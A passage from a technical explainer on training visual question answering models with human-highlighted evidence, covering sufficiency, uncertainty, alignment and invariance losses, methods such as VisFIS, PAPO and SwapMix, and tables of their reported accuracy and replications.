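| Confidence lost when only the model's own top boxes remain | 34.66 points | 73.49 points | −6.68 points | −5.18 points |

On its own, the uncertainty loss reduced average confidence without the evidence from 55.17% to 4.16%, as intended. But when the model is that unsure about a yes/no question, it assigns more than 90% of the probability to answers other than yes or no. Accuracy with only the evidence visible also fell from 48.82% to 10.75%, even though the evidence was all the model needed to answer.

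Ying and colleagues do not explain the collapse, but it probably happened because the model learned to detect masking. During training, boxes filled with −1 appeared only in images for which the target was uniform. The simplest rule that fits these examples is to be unsure whenever such a box appears, regardless of which objects the question is about. When the model later received the evidence region surrounded by blank boxes, it applied the same rule.

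The Sufficiency measure for explanations, in the last row of the table, supports this reading. After uncertainty training, the model lost 73 points of confidence, compared with 35 for the baseline, even though it could see the boxes it supposedly relied on. Accuracy on complete in-distribution images hardly changed, which also fits, since those images have no blank boxes to trigger the rule.

Adding the sufficiency loss makes the rule useless, because the model then also sees blank boxes in images that require a definite answer. With both losses, accuracy on the evidence region recovered to 77.83%. Confidence without the evidence was 41.68%, about half the level with the sufficiency loss alone but ten times the level with the uncertainty loss alone. The model can evidently tell the two kinds of masked image apart some of the time.

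The model's uncertainty could depend partly on how many boxes are blank. CLEVR-XAI images have 15 boxes in these experiments, so if two are important, the uncertainty loss uses an image with two blank boxes and the sufficiency loss uses one with 13. Hiding two unimportant boxes would test this. A model that relies on the evidence should remain confident, while one that relies on the number of blanks should become unsure.

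The choice of boxes seems to matter somewhat. When Ying and colleagues used fixed random masks for only the uncertainty loss in their combined model, out-of-distribution accuracy fell from 43.78% to 41.87%. Accuracy fell further when they used random highlights for the alignment loss.

Training can avoid blank boxes by keeping the image and changing the question. If the question is about a dog and the picture shows only fruit, the evidence is missing and there is no mask to detect. *Regularizing Attention Networks for Anomaly Detection in Visual Question Answering* (2020) applies this idea to attention. In its examples, ordinary VQA models attend strongly to one prominent object even when the question is unrelated to the image. After the paper's regularisation, the attention weights for irrelevant questions are close to uniform, about 0.03 for each of 36 boxes, and relevant questions still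 produce strong attention to the right object. Uniform weights do not guarantee an unsure answer, though, because later layers can produce an answer that doesn't depend on them.

### Rewarding a current model for changing its answer

VLMs that write out their reasoning have no fixed list of answers to spread probability over. A common way to train them is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a question, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. A correct guess gets the same reward as a correct answer based on the image. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined 200 errors made by a model trained this way and attributed 67% of them to misreading the image.

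Their method, PAPO, adds a term that training maximises:

γ · KL(π(o | q, I), π(o | q, I_mask))

Here π is the model's probability for response o given question q, I is the image, I_mask is the same image with most of it blacked out, and γ sets the weight. The term is large when the response is much more likely with the full image than with the masked one.

This rewards a change in the output rather than uncertainty. Suppose the response is a single word and the model gives the four colors probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 when given the full image. If masking the image leaves these probabilities unchanged, the KL term is zero. If masking makes them uniform, the term is 0.45. If masking moves the 0.7 to "green", a wrong answer, the term is 1.17. A confident wrong answer to the masked image is therefore rewarded more than an unsure one, as it is under the "anything but" loss.

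PAPO also penalizes uncertainty. KL has no upper limit, and when it was weighted too heavily, the 7-billion-parameter model began to write words unrelated to the question. The entropy of the model's outputs rose during these collapses for both full and masked images, so Wang and colleagues added a penalty on both entropies. The penalty on masked images discourages the uncertainty that the loss of Ying and colleagues encourages. Used alone, it only delayed the collapse, while the penalty on full images prevented it. Using both gave the best accuracy.

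The masks cover random patches, 60% of the image in the standard setting, rather than regions that people highlighted. If a mask covers the awning and leaves the bananas visible, PAPO still rewards the model for moving away from "yellow". Wang and colleagues also tried masking the patches that DINOv2, an image encoder, rated most salient, but this worked less well than random masking. That result doesn't show how well human highlights would work, because DINOv2 selects patches without using the question. Blacking out the entire image also worked less well than covering 60%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model learning to attend to the image regardless of its content.

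Wang and colleagues report average relative improvements of 4.4% to 17.5% over the baselines. The 17.5% figure comes from a comparison with a baseline whose training collapsed. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, average accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 58.8% for GRPO. About 60% of that gain came from one counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Attend to Evidence* that training signals of this kind encourage a model to rely on the image without directing it to the evidence for the particular answer.

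These accuracies all come from questions with intact images, so they do not show whether the model would abstain when the evidence is missing. A test of this would allow answers such as "the bananas are not visible" and would need three versions of each image: complete, with the evidence hidden, and with an irrelevant region of the same size hidden. The CLEVR-XAI results make the third version necessary. A model that has learned to detect masks will abstain on both altered images, while one that looks for the bananas will abstain only when they are hidden.

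## How is a model trained to ignore irrelevant content?

A model that answers "yellow" from the bananas alone may still change its answer when limes become visible beside them. An invariance objective penalises this change, either by comparing the model's answers to two versions of the image or by penalising the importance scores of unimportant boxes.

### Comparing two answers

Ying and colleagues define the output comparison as

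L_Inv-DA = E_u [KL(f(x_e), f(x_e∪u))]

As before, x_e shows only the evidence region. Here u is a random set of unimportant boxes, resampled at every training step, and x_e∪u shows the evidence region together with those boxes.

Suppose "yellow" and "green" are the only possible answers. The model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 when it sees the bananas alone, but 0.5 each when it also sees the limes. The loss is

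0.8 · ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2 / 0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 nats

Training can reduce this loss either by raising the score for "yellow" when the limes are visible or by lowering it when they are hidden, because the formula does not contain the correct answer. The loss is zero for a model that gives "green" a score of 0.8 both times, and for one that answers from the question alone. Only the ordinary answer loss discourages these behaviors.

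Ismail, Corrada Bravo and Feizi (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, made a similar comparison without human highlights. Their method masks the parts of the input with the smallest gradients and penalises the KL divergence between the model's outputs for the masked and unmasked inputs.

### Penalising importance outside the highlight

The importance penalty can work on the complete image. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the loss

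L = L_answer + λ Σ_d (A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)²

together with a standard penalty on large network weights. A_d is 1 if a person has marked input number d as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and p_k is the model's probability for class k. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink irrelevant gradients instead of enlarging relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. Their method also requires no filler values.

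Ross and colleagues tested a gradient penalty on images of handwritten digits with a small gray patch in one corner. The shade of the patch matched the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. Penalizing the patch's gradients raised test accuracy to about 96%, the level of a network trained on images without patches. Ross and colleagues warn against choosing the penalty's weight, λ, by validation accuracy, since validation images may contain the same misleading patches. They suggest raising λ until the penalty is about as large as the answer loss.

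In *GradMask*, Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to medical scans with outlined lesions or organs. They penalised the gradient of the difference between the two class scores at pixels outside the outline. A pixel that raises both scores equally does not affect the diagnosis, so it adds nothing to the penalty.

Simpson and colleagues trained on 64 or 128 images and got mixed results, averaged over 20 runs. AUC, which measures how well a classifier separates two classes (1 is perfect), rose from 0.809 to 0.836 on liver scans, from 0.864 to 0.877 on heart scans and from 0.776 to 0.783 on pancreas scans. On brain tumours it fell from 0.826 to 0.798.

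Ying and colleagues use one importance score per box and the penalty

L_Inv-FI = ‖ẽ_u‖₁

The loss is the sum of the absolute scores of the unimportant boxes, after all the scores are scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Suppose the scores, which are gradients, are 0.2 for the bananas, 0.6 for the crate and 0.3 for the awning, and only the bananas are important. Scaling divides each score by √(0.2² + 0.6² + 0.3²) = 0.7, so the loss is (0.6 + 0.3) / 0.7 = 1.29. Halving every gradient leaves this loss unchanged, but would cut a squared penalty like that of Ross and colleagues to a quarter. The model can reduce the loss by relying relatively more on the bananas. Gradients of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 reduce it to 0.71. But the loss also falls if the model concentrates its remaining reliance on one unimportant box. Gradients of 0.2, 0.67 and 0 give a loss of 0.96, although the model relies on the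 bananas no more than before.

### What a small gradient guarantees

A gradient of zero guarantees that a sufficiently small change to the input has almost no effect, but a larger change can still have a large effect. Suppose one number u describes the awning, and the score for "green" includes the term 3u². If u is 0 in the training image, the gradient is zero and so is the penalty. But if another stall has an awning with u = 1, the score for "green" rises by 3.

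In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on two input features, one of them irrelevant. With a gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes did not depend on the irrelevant feature at every training point, but it curved between the points. Adding a strong penalty on the network's weights straightened the boundary, but this smooths the whole function and can also weaken its response to relevant features.

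The alternative is to change the irrelevant features during training, as the output comparison does. Heo and colleagues show that this limits the effect of larger changes, provided that training covers the possible values well. It becomes difficult when there are many irrelevant features. In one of their examples, D irrelevant features all equal the correct answer, and one relevant feature equals the answer plus noise with variance 1/K. A linear model trained with random noise on the irrelevant features gives them a combined weight of

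D / (D + K)

With K = 10, ten irrelevant features together get half the total weight, and 90 irrelevant features get 90% of it. The added noise averages out over many features, so together they remain a reliable shortcut. Heo and colleagues got their best results by combining perturbations with a gradient penalty.

### More agreement without more accuracy

Ying and colleagues tested each loss separately. The table also includes saliency guided training and their random-subset control, neither of which uses highlights. "Agreement" is how often the model's answer from the evidence alone stays the same when random unimportant boxes are added.

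| UpDn on CLEVR-XAI | Answer loss only | Output comparison | Importance penalty | Saliency guided | Random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 71.37% | 71.17% | 71.41% | 71.50% | 71.73% |
| Out-of-distribution accuracy | 36.80% | 35.91% | 38.88% | 37.71% | 39.08% |
| Agreement | 77.89% | 93.12% | 76.34% | 92.17% | 92.59% |
| Accuracy with only the evidence region visible | 48.82% | 72.53% | 45.31% | 73.00% | 73.59% |

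The output comparison raised agreement by 15 points, but random subsets raised it by almost as much, so most of the gain seems to come from training with blank boxes. The comparison loss clearly did not improve out-of-distribution accuracy, which fell by 0.9 points. That drop is within the baseline's one-point margin of error, so the loss may not have done any real harm.

One likely reason is that the out-of-distribution test changes how common each type of question is, not what surrounds the evidence, so a model gains little on it by ignoring irrelevant boxes. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) used a test that changes the irrelevant content. Their network had to tell whether an image contained one cross or two. In training, a box in one of the bottom corners indicated the answer, and in the test the box was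 in the opposite corner.

An ordinary network learned to use the box and got an AUC of about 0 on the reversed images, ranking them almost entirely the wrong way round. Viviano and colleagues then penalised the difference between the network's internal activations for the original image and for a copy with everything except the crosses scrambled, and the network learned to count the crosses. The gradient penalties of Ross and colleagues and of GradMask also stopped the network from depending on the box, but training was unstable and never reached the best performance. In this test, where the irrelevant content changed, comparing two versions of the image worked better than penalising gradients.

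The importance penalty failed to improve agreement for a different reason. For this experiment, Ying and colleagues computed the scores by hiding every box except one and measuring the effect on the correct answer. The penalty trains the model not to react to limes shown alone, but limes can still change its answer when they appear next to bananas, which is what the agreement score measures.

It is less clear why the importance penalty raised out-of-distribution accuracy by 2.1 points. Random subsets gave a slightly larger gain without highlights, and random highlights did not harm this term in the combined model, so the human highlights may contribute little. Ying and colleagues also tested an adaptation of GradMask, which penalises gradients. The adaptation scored 37.5% on the same questions and stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline on the out-of-distribution questions of GQA and VQA-HAT.

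### Replacing the other objects

Real images contain other objects rather than blank boxes, so Gupta, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SwapMix*, replaced the features of irrelevant objects with those of other objects from the dataset. They used GQA's question programs to identify the boxes that a question does not require. For each box, they tried ten objects of other, mostly similar classes, such as a car for a bus, and ten of the same class with different attributes, such as a yellow bus for a red one, changing one box at a time.

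MCAN, an attention-based VQA model, changed its answer after at least one swap for 45% of the questions it had answered correctly. This worst-case measure rises with the number of swaps. An image with 30 irrelevant boxes gets 600 swaps. If each swap independently had a 0.1% chance of changing the answer, about 45% of answers would change at least once. When Gupta and colleagues halved the number of swaps, the figure fell to 38%. So the result doesn't mean that an ordinary change of background alters almost half of the answers.

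They then trained models with the same kind of swaps. Each irrelevant box had a 0.5 probability of being replaced, and the correct answer remained the target. They also trained models on "perfect sight" inputs, which replace the detector's features with each object's annotated name, attributes and position.

| Model and inputs | Accuracy | Correct answers changed by a swap | Accuracy under every swap |
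|---|---|---|---|
| MCAN, detector features | 70.55% | 45.05% | 38.77% |
| with swap training | 61.04% | 26.94% | 44.61% |
| MCAN, perfect sight | 90.34% | 16.40% | 75.53% |
| with swap training | 88.10% | 11.65% | 77.83% |
| LXMERT, detector features | 83.78% | 10.10% | 75.32% |
| with swap training | 83.72% | 7.31% | 77.60% |

Swap training made MCAN less sensitive to irrelevant objects but lowered its ordinary accuracy by 9.5 points. Perfect sight reduced the sensitivity further and raised accuracy by almost 20 points. Gupta and colleagues conclude that much of the reliance on context comes from poor visual features. Overlapping boxes may also contribute, because a box around a nearby object can include part of the object the question is about, such as a woman's dress, and swapping it removes real evidence. The LXMERT results with detector features are hard to interpret because LXMERT's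 pretraining included the test images. With perfect sight, LXMERT was no more robust than MCAN.

### Distractors in current models

To test current VLMs, researchers add irrelevant content to the image or the prompt. One robustness test in *RECAP* (2026) pastes a small, unrelated icon into a corner of the image. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) introduces a harder test, Distract-Bench, which adds plausible but irrelevant content that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Models fail on this test in very different ways than they do on ordinary image corruption. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) varied the number and meaning of visual distractors and found that accuracy fell although the models did not reason for longer. Earlier work had found that language models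 given irrelevant text do write longer reasoning, but that it is less effective.

In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM with a loss very similar to the output comparison. Their distractors are whole images shown alongside the relevant one. Across three open VLMs with 7 to 8 billion parameters, five distractors lowered accuracy by an average of 13.3 points. Black images of the same size lowered it by 3.2 points, so most of the drop came from the distractors' content.

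Telling Qwen2.5-VL which image to use recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points it had lost, so finding the right image was just part of the models' difficulty. Huynh and colleagues then blocked attention from text tokens to the distractors in nine middle layers. This corrected 47% of the answers that the distractors had made wrong, but introduced errors in 5% of those that had stayed correct. Irrelevant visual content apparently enters the model's representation of the question and affects the answer from there.

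Their training loss is

L = L_answer + (λ/4) Σ_N KL(p_0, p_N), for N = 1, 2, 4 and 8

where p_0 is the model's distribution over the answer options when it sees only the relevant image, and p_N is its distribution with N distractors added. Training treats p_0 as fixed. In the earlier example, this loss can only raise "yellow" when the limes are visible, and it cannot lower "yellow" when they are hidden.

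The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks. A question counts as correct only if the model chooses the right option in every rotation of the option order.

| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | Relevant image only | With five distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.7% | 51.4% |
| Trained on images with distractors | 72.0% | 64.1% |
| with KL loss, λ = 0.1 | 73.7% | 63.8% |
| with KL loss, λ = 1 | 74.8% | 67.0% |
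| with KL loss, λ = 2 | 73.5% | 65.2% |

Ordinary training on images with distractors accounts for 12.7 of the 15.6 points gained with five distractors. The KL loss mattered more on MIMIC, a counting benchmark. There, training with distractors alone lowered average accuracy under distraction from 64.1% to 56.4%, and adding the KL loss with λ = 1 raised it to 65.8%.

This result is better than that of the output comparison on CLEVR-XAI. Possible reasons are that the distractors are real images instead of blank boxes, the answer loss also applies to the distracted inputs, and the test changes the same thing as the training. The method needs no highlights within the image, so the result does not show whether a model can learn to ignore irrelevant objects in the same photograph.

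### When the background is evidence

Content outside a highlight can be useful, but all of these losses discourage the model from using it. Suppose a highlighted object is blurred and could be a kettle or a watering can. From the object alone, the model gives each a probability of 0.5. When the input also includes the kitchen around it, the model correctly raises the probability of "kettle" to 0.8. The output comparison then imposes a loss of 0.22 nats for this sensible inference. The importance penalty also discourages it by pushing the kitchen's score towards zero.

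SwapMix provides some evidence that models use context in this way. Swap training lowered MCAN's accuracy by 9.5 points with detector features but only 2.2 with perfect sight, which suggests that the surroundings had been making up for unclear objects. Gupta and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to the removal of biases, and they prefer to judge models by accuracy under every swap. Their ordinary test can't show whether they are right, because its questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. A sound inference from the kitchen and an accidental correlation would both raise accuracy on it. Their effects would differ on photographs where the accidental correlation no longer holds.

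The objection is weaker when the changes preserve the useful context. If SwapMix replaces a toaster with a blender, the room is still recognisably a kitchen. Huynh and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by screening out distractor images that could help answer the question. Ross and colleagues use a soft penalty, partly because human annotations can be imprecise. The model can still use a feature marked as irrelevant if it improves the answers enough.

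In VQA-HAT, workers made the highlights by sharpening parts of a blurred image. Both they and the people who tested their highlights could still see the rest of the image as a blur, so they could recognise a kitchen without anyone sharpening it. The highlight might therefore cover only the kettle, even though people had used the kitchen to identify it. An invariance loss would then train the model to ignore context that people had relied on.

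## What happens when the objectives are combined?

Some of the objectives have side effects that another objective could correct. The sufficiency loss made UpDn overconfident when the evidence was hidden, and the uncertainty loss made it unsure whenever it saw a blank box. VisFIS (Visual Feature Importance Supervision), the method of Ying and colleagues, therefore trains on all four objectives and the ordinary answer loss together:

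L = λ₁ L_answer + λ₂ L_Suff + λ₃ L_Unc + λ₄ L_Align + λ₅ L_Inv-FI

Each λ is a weight. For invariance, VisFIS penalizes the importance scores of unimportant boxes, because this gave better accuracy than comparing the model's outputs.

### One training step

Suppose the fruit stall has four boxes, for the bananas, the crate, the awning and the limes. Their human scores are 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the bananas count as important. The possible answers are "yellow", "green", "brown" and "red". One training step then consists of the following calculations:

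1. The model receives the complete image and gives "yellow" a probability of 0.80, so the answer loss is 0.22.
2. The software computes the gradient of the score for "yellow" with respect to each box, and adds up the derivatives within the box. Suppose this gives importance scores of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.
3. The alignment loss is one minus the cosine between these scores and the human ones, which is 0.27.
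4. The importance penalty adds up the scaled scores of the three unimportant boxes: (0.6 + 0.3 + 0) / 0.7 = 1.29.
5. The model receives only the bananas and gives "yellow" 0.40, so the sufficiency loss is 0.92.
6. The model receives everything except the bananas and gives the four answers 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the uncertainty loss is 0.43.
7. With every weight at 1, the total is about 3.1. The software differentiates this total and updates the network once.

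The model processes three inputs per question instead of one, and the importance scores require an extra backward pass. This is practical for models of this size. Ying and colleagues report training times of about an hour for UpDn on an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, and about six hours for LXMERT on an A100, a data-center chip. They don't give separate times for VisFIS and ordinary training.

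For UpDn, Ying and colleagues tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and settled on 1 for all four objectives. For LXMERT, they kept 1 for the sufficiency and uncertainty losses but used 0.001 for the importance penalty and one millionth for alignment, so VisFIS on LXMERT is mostly training on masked images. They tuned one setting at a time and chose the weights of the two importance-based terms using leave-one-out scores and a filler of zeros. They later changed both the explanation method and the filler without retuning the weights, so other weights might work better.

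Surprisingly, plain gradients worked about as well as Expected Gradients in the full combination. Accuracy on CLEVR-XAI development questions was 72.55% with plain gradients, 72.43% with Expected Gradients, and 71.92% with scores from showing one box at a time. The first two are too close to say that plain gradients are better, but they need less computation and are evidently good enough. When Ying and colleagues used the alignment loss alone, Expected Gradients was ahead by 0.8 points. Using more computation for each explanation didn't help. Going from 2 extra passes to 30 changed accuracy from 71.80% to 71.54% for Expected Gradients and from 71.05% to 71.18% for SHAP.

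The methods that need more computation also need a rule about which outputs the loss may change. Suppose the score for "yellow" is 5 with the complete image and 4 with the bananas hidden, so the leave-one-out score of the bananas is 1. Training could raise this to 2 by increasing the first output to 6 or reducing the second to 3. Increasing the first would change how the model answers complete images, which Ying and colleagues want to leave mainly to the answer loss. They therefore apply a stop-gradient, which treats the output for the complete image as a constant when the importance score is differentiated. They do the same with the output for an image with every box hidden. The rule does not apply to the final version of VisFIS because it uses plain gradients, which use neither output as a reference point.

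### Accuracy compared with earlier methods

The table gives UpDn's accuracy on in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) questions, with 95% confidence intervals. The GQA results come from GQA-101k, a version reduced to 101,000 training questions, and the VQA-HAT results cover only "other" questions. "Random subsets" is the control that trains on randomly masked images without highlights.

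| Training | CLEVR-XAI, OOD | GQA-101k, OOD | VQA-HAT, OOD | CLEVR-XAI, ID | GQA-101k, ID | VQA-HAT, ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer loss only | 36.80 ± 1.00 | 31.80 ± 0.64 | 28.76 ± 1.10 | 71.37 ± 0.57 | 51.82 ± 0.62 | 37.53 ± 1.32 |
| Random subsets | 39.08 ± 0.80 | 31.65 ± 0.82 | 29.34 ± 1.03 | 71.72 ± 0.57 | 51.59 ± 0.65 | 37.99 ± 1.35 |
| HINT | 37.96 ± 1.00 | 31.99 ± 0.77 | 27.38 ± 1.27 | 71.32 ± 0.58 | 51.38 ± 0.62 | 36.93 ± 1.37 |
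| Self-critical reasoning | 37.31 ± 0.86 | 31.61 ± 0.78 | 28.26 ± 1.15 | 71.48 ± 0.64 | 51.54 ± 0.67 | 37.24 ± 1.32 |
| Simpson and colleagues | 37.54 ± 0.71 | 31.99 ± 0.77 | 28.73 ± 1.44 | 71.22 ± 0.60 | 52.10 ± 0.68 | 37.66 ± 1.30 |
| Chang and colleagues | 35.38 ± 0.92 | 30.40 ± 0.86 | 17.98 ± 1.75 | 70.77 ± 0.56 | 50.29 ± 0.65 | 32.55 ± 1.41 |
| Singla and colleagues | 38.25 ± 1.39 | 32.58 ± 0.59 | 29.25 ± 2.12 | 71.54 ± 0.58 | 52.42 ± 0.66 | 38.28 ± 1.37 |
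| VisFIS | 43.78 ± 1.11 | 34.88 ± 0.80 | 31.21 ± 1.28 | 72.82 ± 0.56 | 54.81 ± 0.61 | 38.75 ± 1.35 |
| VisFIS, random highlights | 33.28 ± 1.03 | 29.93 ± 0.89 | 27.51 ± 1.17 | 69.70 ± 0.67 | 49.82 ± 0.62 | 37.16 ± 1.30 |

VisFIS has the highest accuracy in every column. On CLEVR-XAI, it beats random subsets, the strongest baseline without highlights, by 4.7 ± 1.4 points out of distribution and 1.1 ± 0.5 points in distribution. Out of distribution, it beats the answer loss alone by 7.0 points on CLEVR-XAI, 3.1 on GQA-101k and 2.5 on VQA-HAT. On VQA-HAT, random subsets account for 0.6 of the 2.5 points.

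On GQA-101k, VisFIS raised accuracy by about 3 points on both kinds of questions. The accuracy gap between them stayed at 20 points, so the model remained just as sensitive to the change in question types. On CLEVR-XAI, the gap narrowed from 34.6 to 29.0 points.

With LXMERT on CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS raised out-of-distribution accuracy from 73.76% to 74.83% and in-distribution accuracy from 86.91% to 87.39%, both statistically significant gains. HINT, a single ranking loss, reached 74.56% out of distribution, so the full combination added little beyond it on this model.

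The comparison with earlier methods gives VisFIS some advantage, because Ying and colleagues tuned only the weights for HINT and self-critical reasoning but also tuned the filler and the explanation method for VisFIS. Their adaptation of Chang and colleagues' method kept the shuffled filler, which works badly on box features, so its poor results are weak evidence against the underlying idea. However, they chose all settings on CLEVR-XAI and selected models on in-distribution development questions, so they did not fit the method to the out-of-distribution tests.

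VisFIS also has a smaller lead when the VQA-HAT test includes yes/no and number questions. Out-of-distribution accuracy rises from 38.95% to 40.49%. In distribution, Singla and colleagues' method is slightly ahead, at 52.93% compared with 52.79% for VisFIS.

### How the terms correct one another

Ying and colleagues tested three combinations on CLEVR-XAI. "Agreement" again means how often the model gives the same answer when random unimportant boxes appear alongside the evidence.

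| UpDn on CLEVR-XAI | OOD accuracy | Accuracy, evidence only | Agreement | Confidence without evidence | Plausibility (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer loss only | 36.80% | 48.82% | 77.89% | 55.17% | 28.82 |
| Random subsets | 39.08% | 73.59% | 92.59% | 60.93% | 17.32 |
| Sufficiency | 40.91% | 76.94% | 90.82% | 81.42% | 16.27 |
| Sufficiency and alignment | 41.63% | 78.55% | 89.69% | 80.02% | 35.73 |
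| Sufficiency and uncertainty | 41.54% | 77.83% | 89.70% | 41.68% | 23.41 |
| VisFIS | 43.78% | 76.65% | 91.72% | 43.64% | 22.67 |

The sufficiency and uncertainty losses are the clearest example of complementary terms, because each corrects the other's main side effect. The alignment loss corrects a different side effect. Training on the evidence alone lowered plausibility from 28.82 to 16.27, and adding the alignment loss raised it to 35.73. However, the alignment loss barely reduced overconfidence, which fell from 81.42% to 80.02%.

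With all the terms together, plausibility fell back to 22.67, below that of the model trained on answers alone. This is odd because the method trains the model's importance scores to resemble the human ones. A likely reason is that the loss and the test use different importance scores. VisFIS aligns gradients computed on the complete image with the human scores, while the plausibility test shows the model one box at a time with all the others blank. The sufficiency and uncertainty losses change how the model responds to blank boxes, so they can alter the test scores even if the gradients remain well aligned.

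Combining the four objectives improves out-of-distribution accuracy by 7.0 points, less than the 12.5-point sum of their separate gains (4.1, 1.5, 2.1 and 4.8). The gains from sufficiency and alignment overlap almost completely, since alignment alone gives 41.61% accuracy and using both gives 41.63%. Adding the uncertainty loss and the importance penalty raises accuracy by another 2.2 points. This increase is hard to attribute to either term because Ying and colleagues report no combination of exactly three objectives. The explanation methods also differ, since alignment on its own used Expected Gradients and the importance penalty on its own used single-box scores, while VisFIS uses plain gradients for both.

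Random subsets come close to VisFIS in accuracy when only the evidence is visible, and they slightly exceed it in agreement. They do not make the model less confident when the evidence is hidden, so the uncertainty loss is still needed for that.

### Where the human information enters

When all its highlights are random, VisFIS has lower out-of-distribution accuracy than ordinary training, by 3.5 points on CLEVR-XAI, 1.9 on GQA-101k and 1.3 on VQA-HAT, and by 2.0 points with LXMERT on CLEVR-XAI. By contrast, Shrestha and colleagues found that random highlights worked as well as human ones for HINT and self-critical reasoning. The gain from VisFIS can't be a general effect of adding more losses, because the same losses reduce accuracy when the highlights are random.

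To find out which terms use the human information, Ying and colleagues gave random highlights to one term at a time and human highlights to the other three.

| UpDn on CLEVR-XAI | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Change in OOD accuracy from VisFIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisFIS, all highlights human | 72.82% | 43.78% | |
| Random for sufficiency | 69.93% | 36.70% | −7.1 points |
| Random for alignment | 71.27% | 39.58% | −4.2 points |
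| Random for uncertainty | 72.51% | 41.87% | −1.9 points |
| Random for the importance penalty | 72.59% | 44.20% | +0.4 points |

Using random highlights for the sufficiency term removes the entire gain, but this doesn't show that the term provides the entire gain. Each image keeps the same random mask throughout training, which is itself harmful when the mask hides the evidence. When Ying and colleagues used the sufficiency loss alone, human highlights were only 1.8 points better than random subsets that changed throughout training. A fairer test would use such changing subsets for the sufficiency term in the full combination and human highlights for the other terms.

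Random highlights in the alignment term also seem to reduce accuracy, which is 39.58%, compared with 41.54% for the model that uses only sufficiency and uncertainty. With random highlights in the uncertainty term, accuracy is 41.87%, close to the 41.63% for sufficiency and alignment alone, so the wrong highlights there probably cancel the term's benefit without doing much further harm.

The importance penalty works just as well with random highlights, so its contribution does not seem to depend on knowing which boxes are unimportant. The penalty may work by encouraging the model to rely on fewer boxes. Because the scores are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the sum of their absolute values is smallest when one box has all the importance. Penalizing random boxes could therefore still discourage the model from spreading its reliance over the whole image.

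The human highlights apparently contribute mainly by determining which boxes must be sufficient for an answer and which should have large gradients. They contribute less through the uncertainty term. But this breakdown comes from one model on synthetic scenes with exact masks, and the terms may behave differently when highlights are smeared or incomplete.

### Thresholds, new splits and more data

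The results could depend on the threshold for calling a box important. On CLEVR-XAI, Ying and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.1 to 0.98 and found improvements over a wide range, especially out of distribution. The threshold could matter more on VQA-HAT, where the marks spill over onto neighboring objects, than on CLEVR-XAI, where the highlights follow the outlines of the objects exactly.

The choice of split matters more. Ying and colleagues also trained VisFIS on their three new random splits of CLEVR-XAI.

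| CLEVR-XAI split | Answer loss only, OOD | VisFIS, OOD | Gain OOD | Gain ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.80% | 43.78% | 7.0 points | 1.5 points |
| New split 1 | 50.40% | 52.79% | 2.4 points | 2.0 points |
| New split 2 | 57.73% | 60.28% | 2.6 points | 1.8 points |
| New split 3 | 58.75% | 62.14% | 3.4 points | 1.6 points |

VisFIS helped on every split, so the improvement is not specific to one of them, but the gain on the original split looks unusually large. A gain of 2 to 3 points is a better estimate of what to expect, and is about what VisFIS achieved on the two photograph datasets. Ying and colleagues did not report the random-subset control on the new splits, so it is unclear how much of these smaller gains depends on the highlights.

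Another experiment varied the training set from 5,000 to 600,000 GQA questions. Highlights improved out-of-distribution accuracy most clearly with 10,000 to 300,000 questions, although some improvement remained possible with more. The model may not learn to recognize the highlighted objects well enough to benefit if it has very little data. With a lot of data, it may learn from the answers alone much of what it would have learned from the highlights.

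### Results from other researchers

Ying and colleagues published their code, which includes a setting that switches to random highlights. Researchers at the University of Bremen later ran three sets of experiments with VisFIS. In *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023) trained UpDn on GQA-101k with features from a different object detector. Reich and Schultz used the published code on a larger GQA split and on VQA-HAT, with word vectors instead of the usual box features. The table compares the original results with theirs under ordinary conditions, before any repair of missing evidence.

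| Experiment | Training questions | Baseline, OOD | VisFIS, OOD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA-101k, UpDn, original | 101,000 | 31.80% | 34.88% | +3.1 points |
| GQA-101k, UpDn, Reich and colleagues | 101,000 | 30.83% | 33.42% | +2.6 points |
| Large GQA split, UpDn, Reich and Schultz | 580,000 | 43.18% | 44.06% | +0.9 points |
| Large GQA split, LXMERT, Reich and Schultz | 580,000 | 51.79% | 47.43% | −4.4 points |
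| VQA-HAT, UpDn, original | 36,000 | 28.76% | 31.21% | +2.5 points |
| VQA-HAT, UpDn, Reich and Schultz | 32,000 | 24.38% | 24.13% | −0.3 points |

The GQA-101k experiment is the closest to a replication and largely confirms the original result. In-distribution accuracy also rose, from 51.4% to 53.3%, while HINT stayed within about half a point of the baseline on both tests. These figures are medians over five runs, and individual baseline runs differed from the median by up to 2 points. After training on the full balanced dataset, VisFIS raised accuracy on the standard GQA validation questions from 55.5% to 57.1%.

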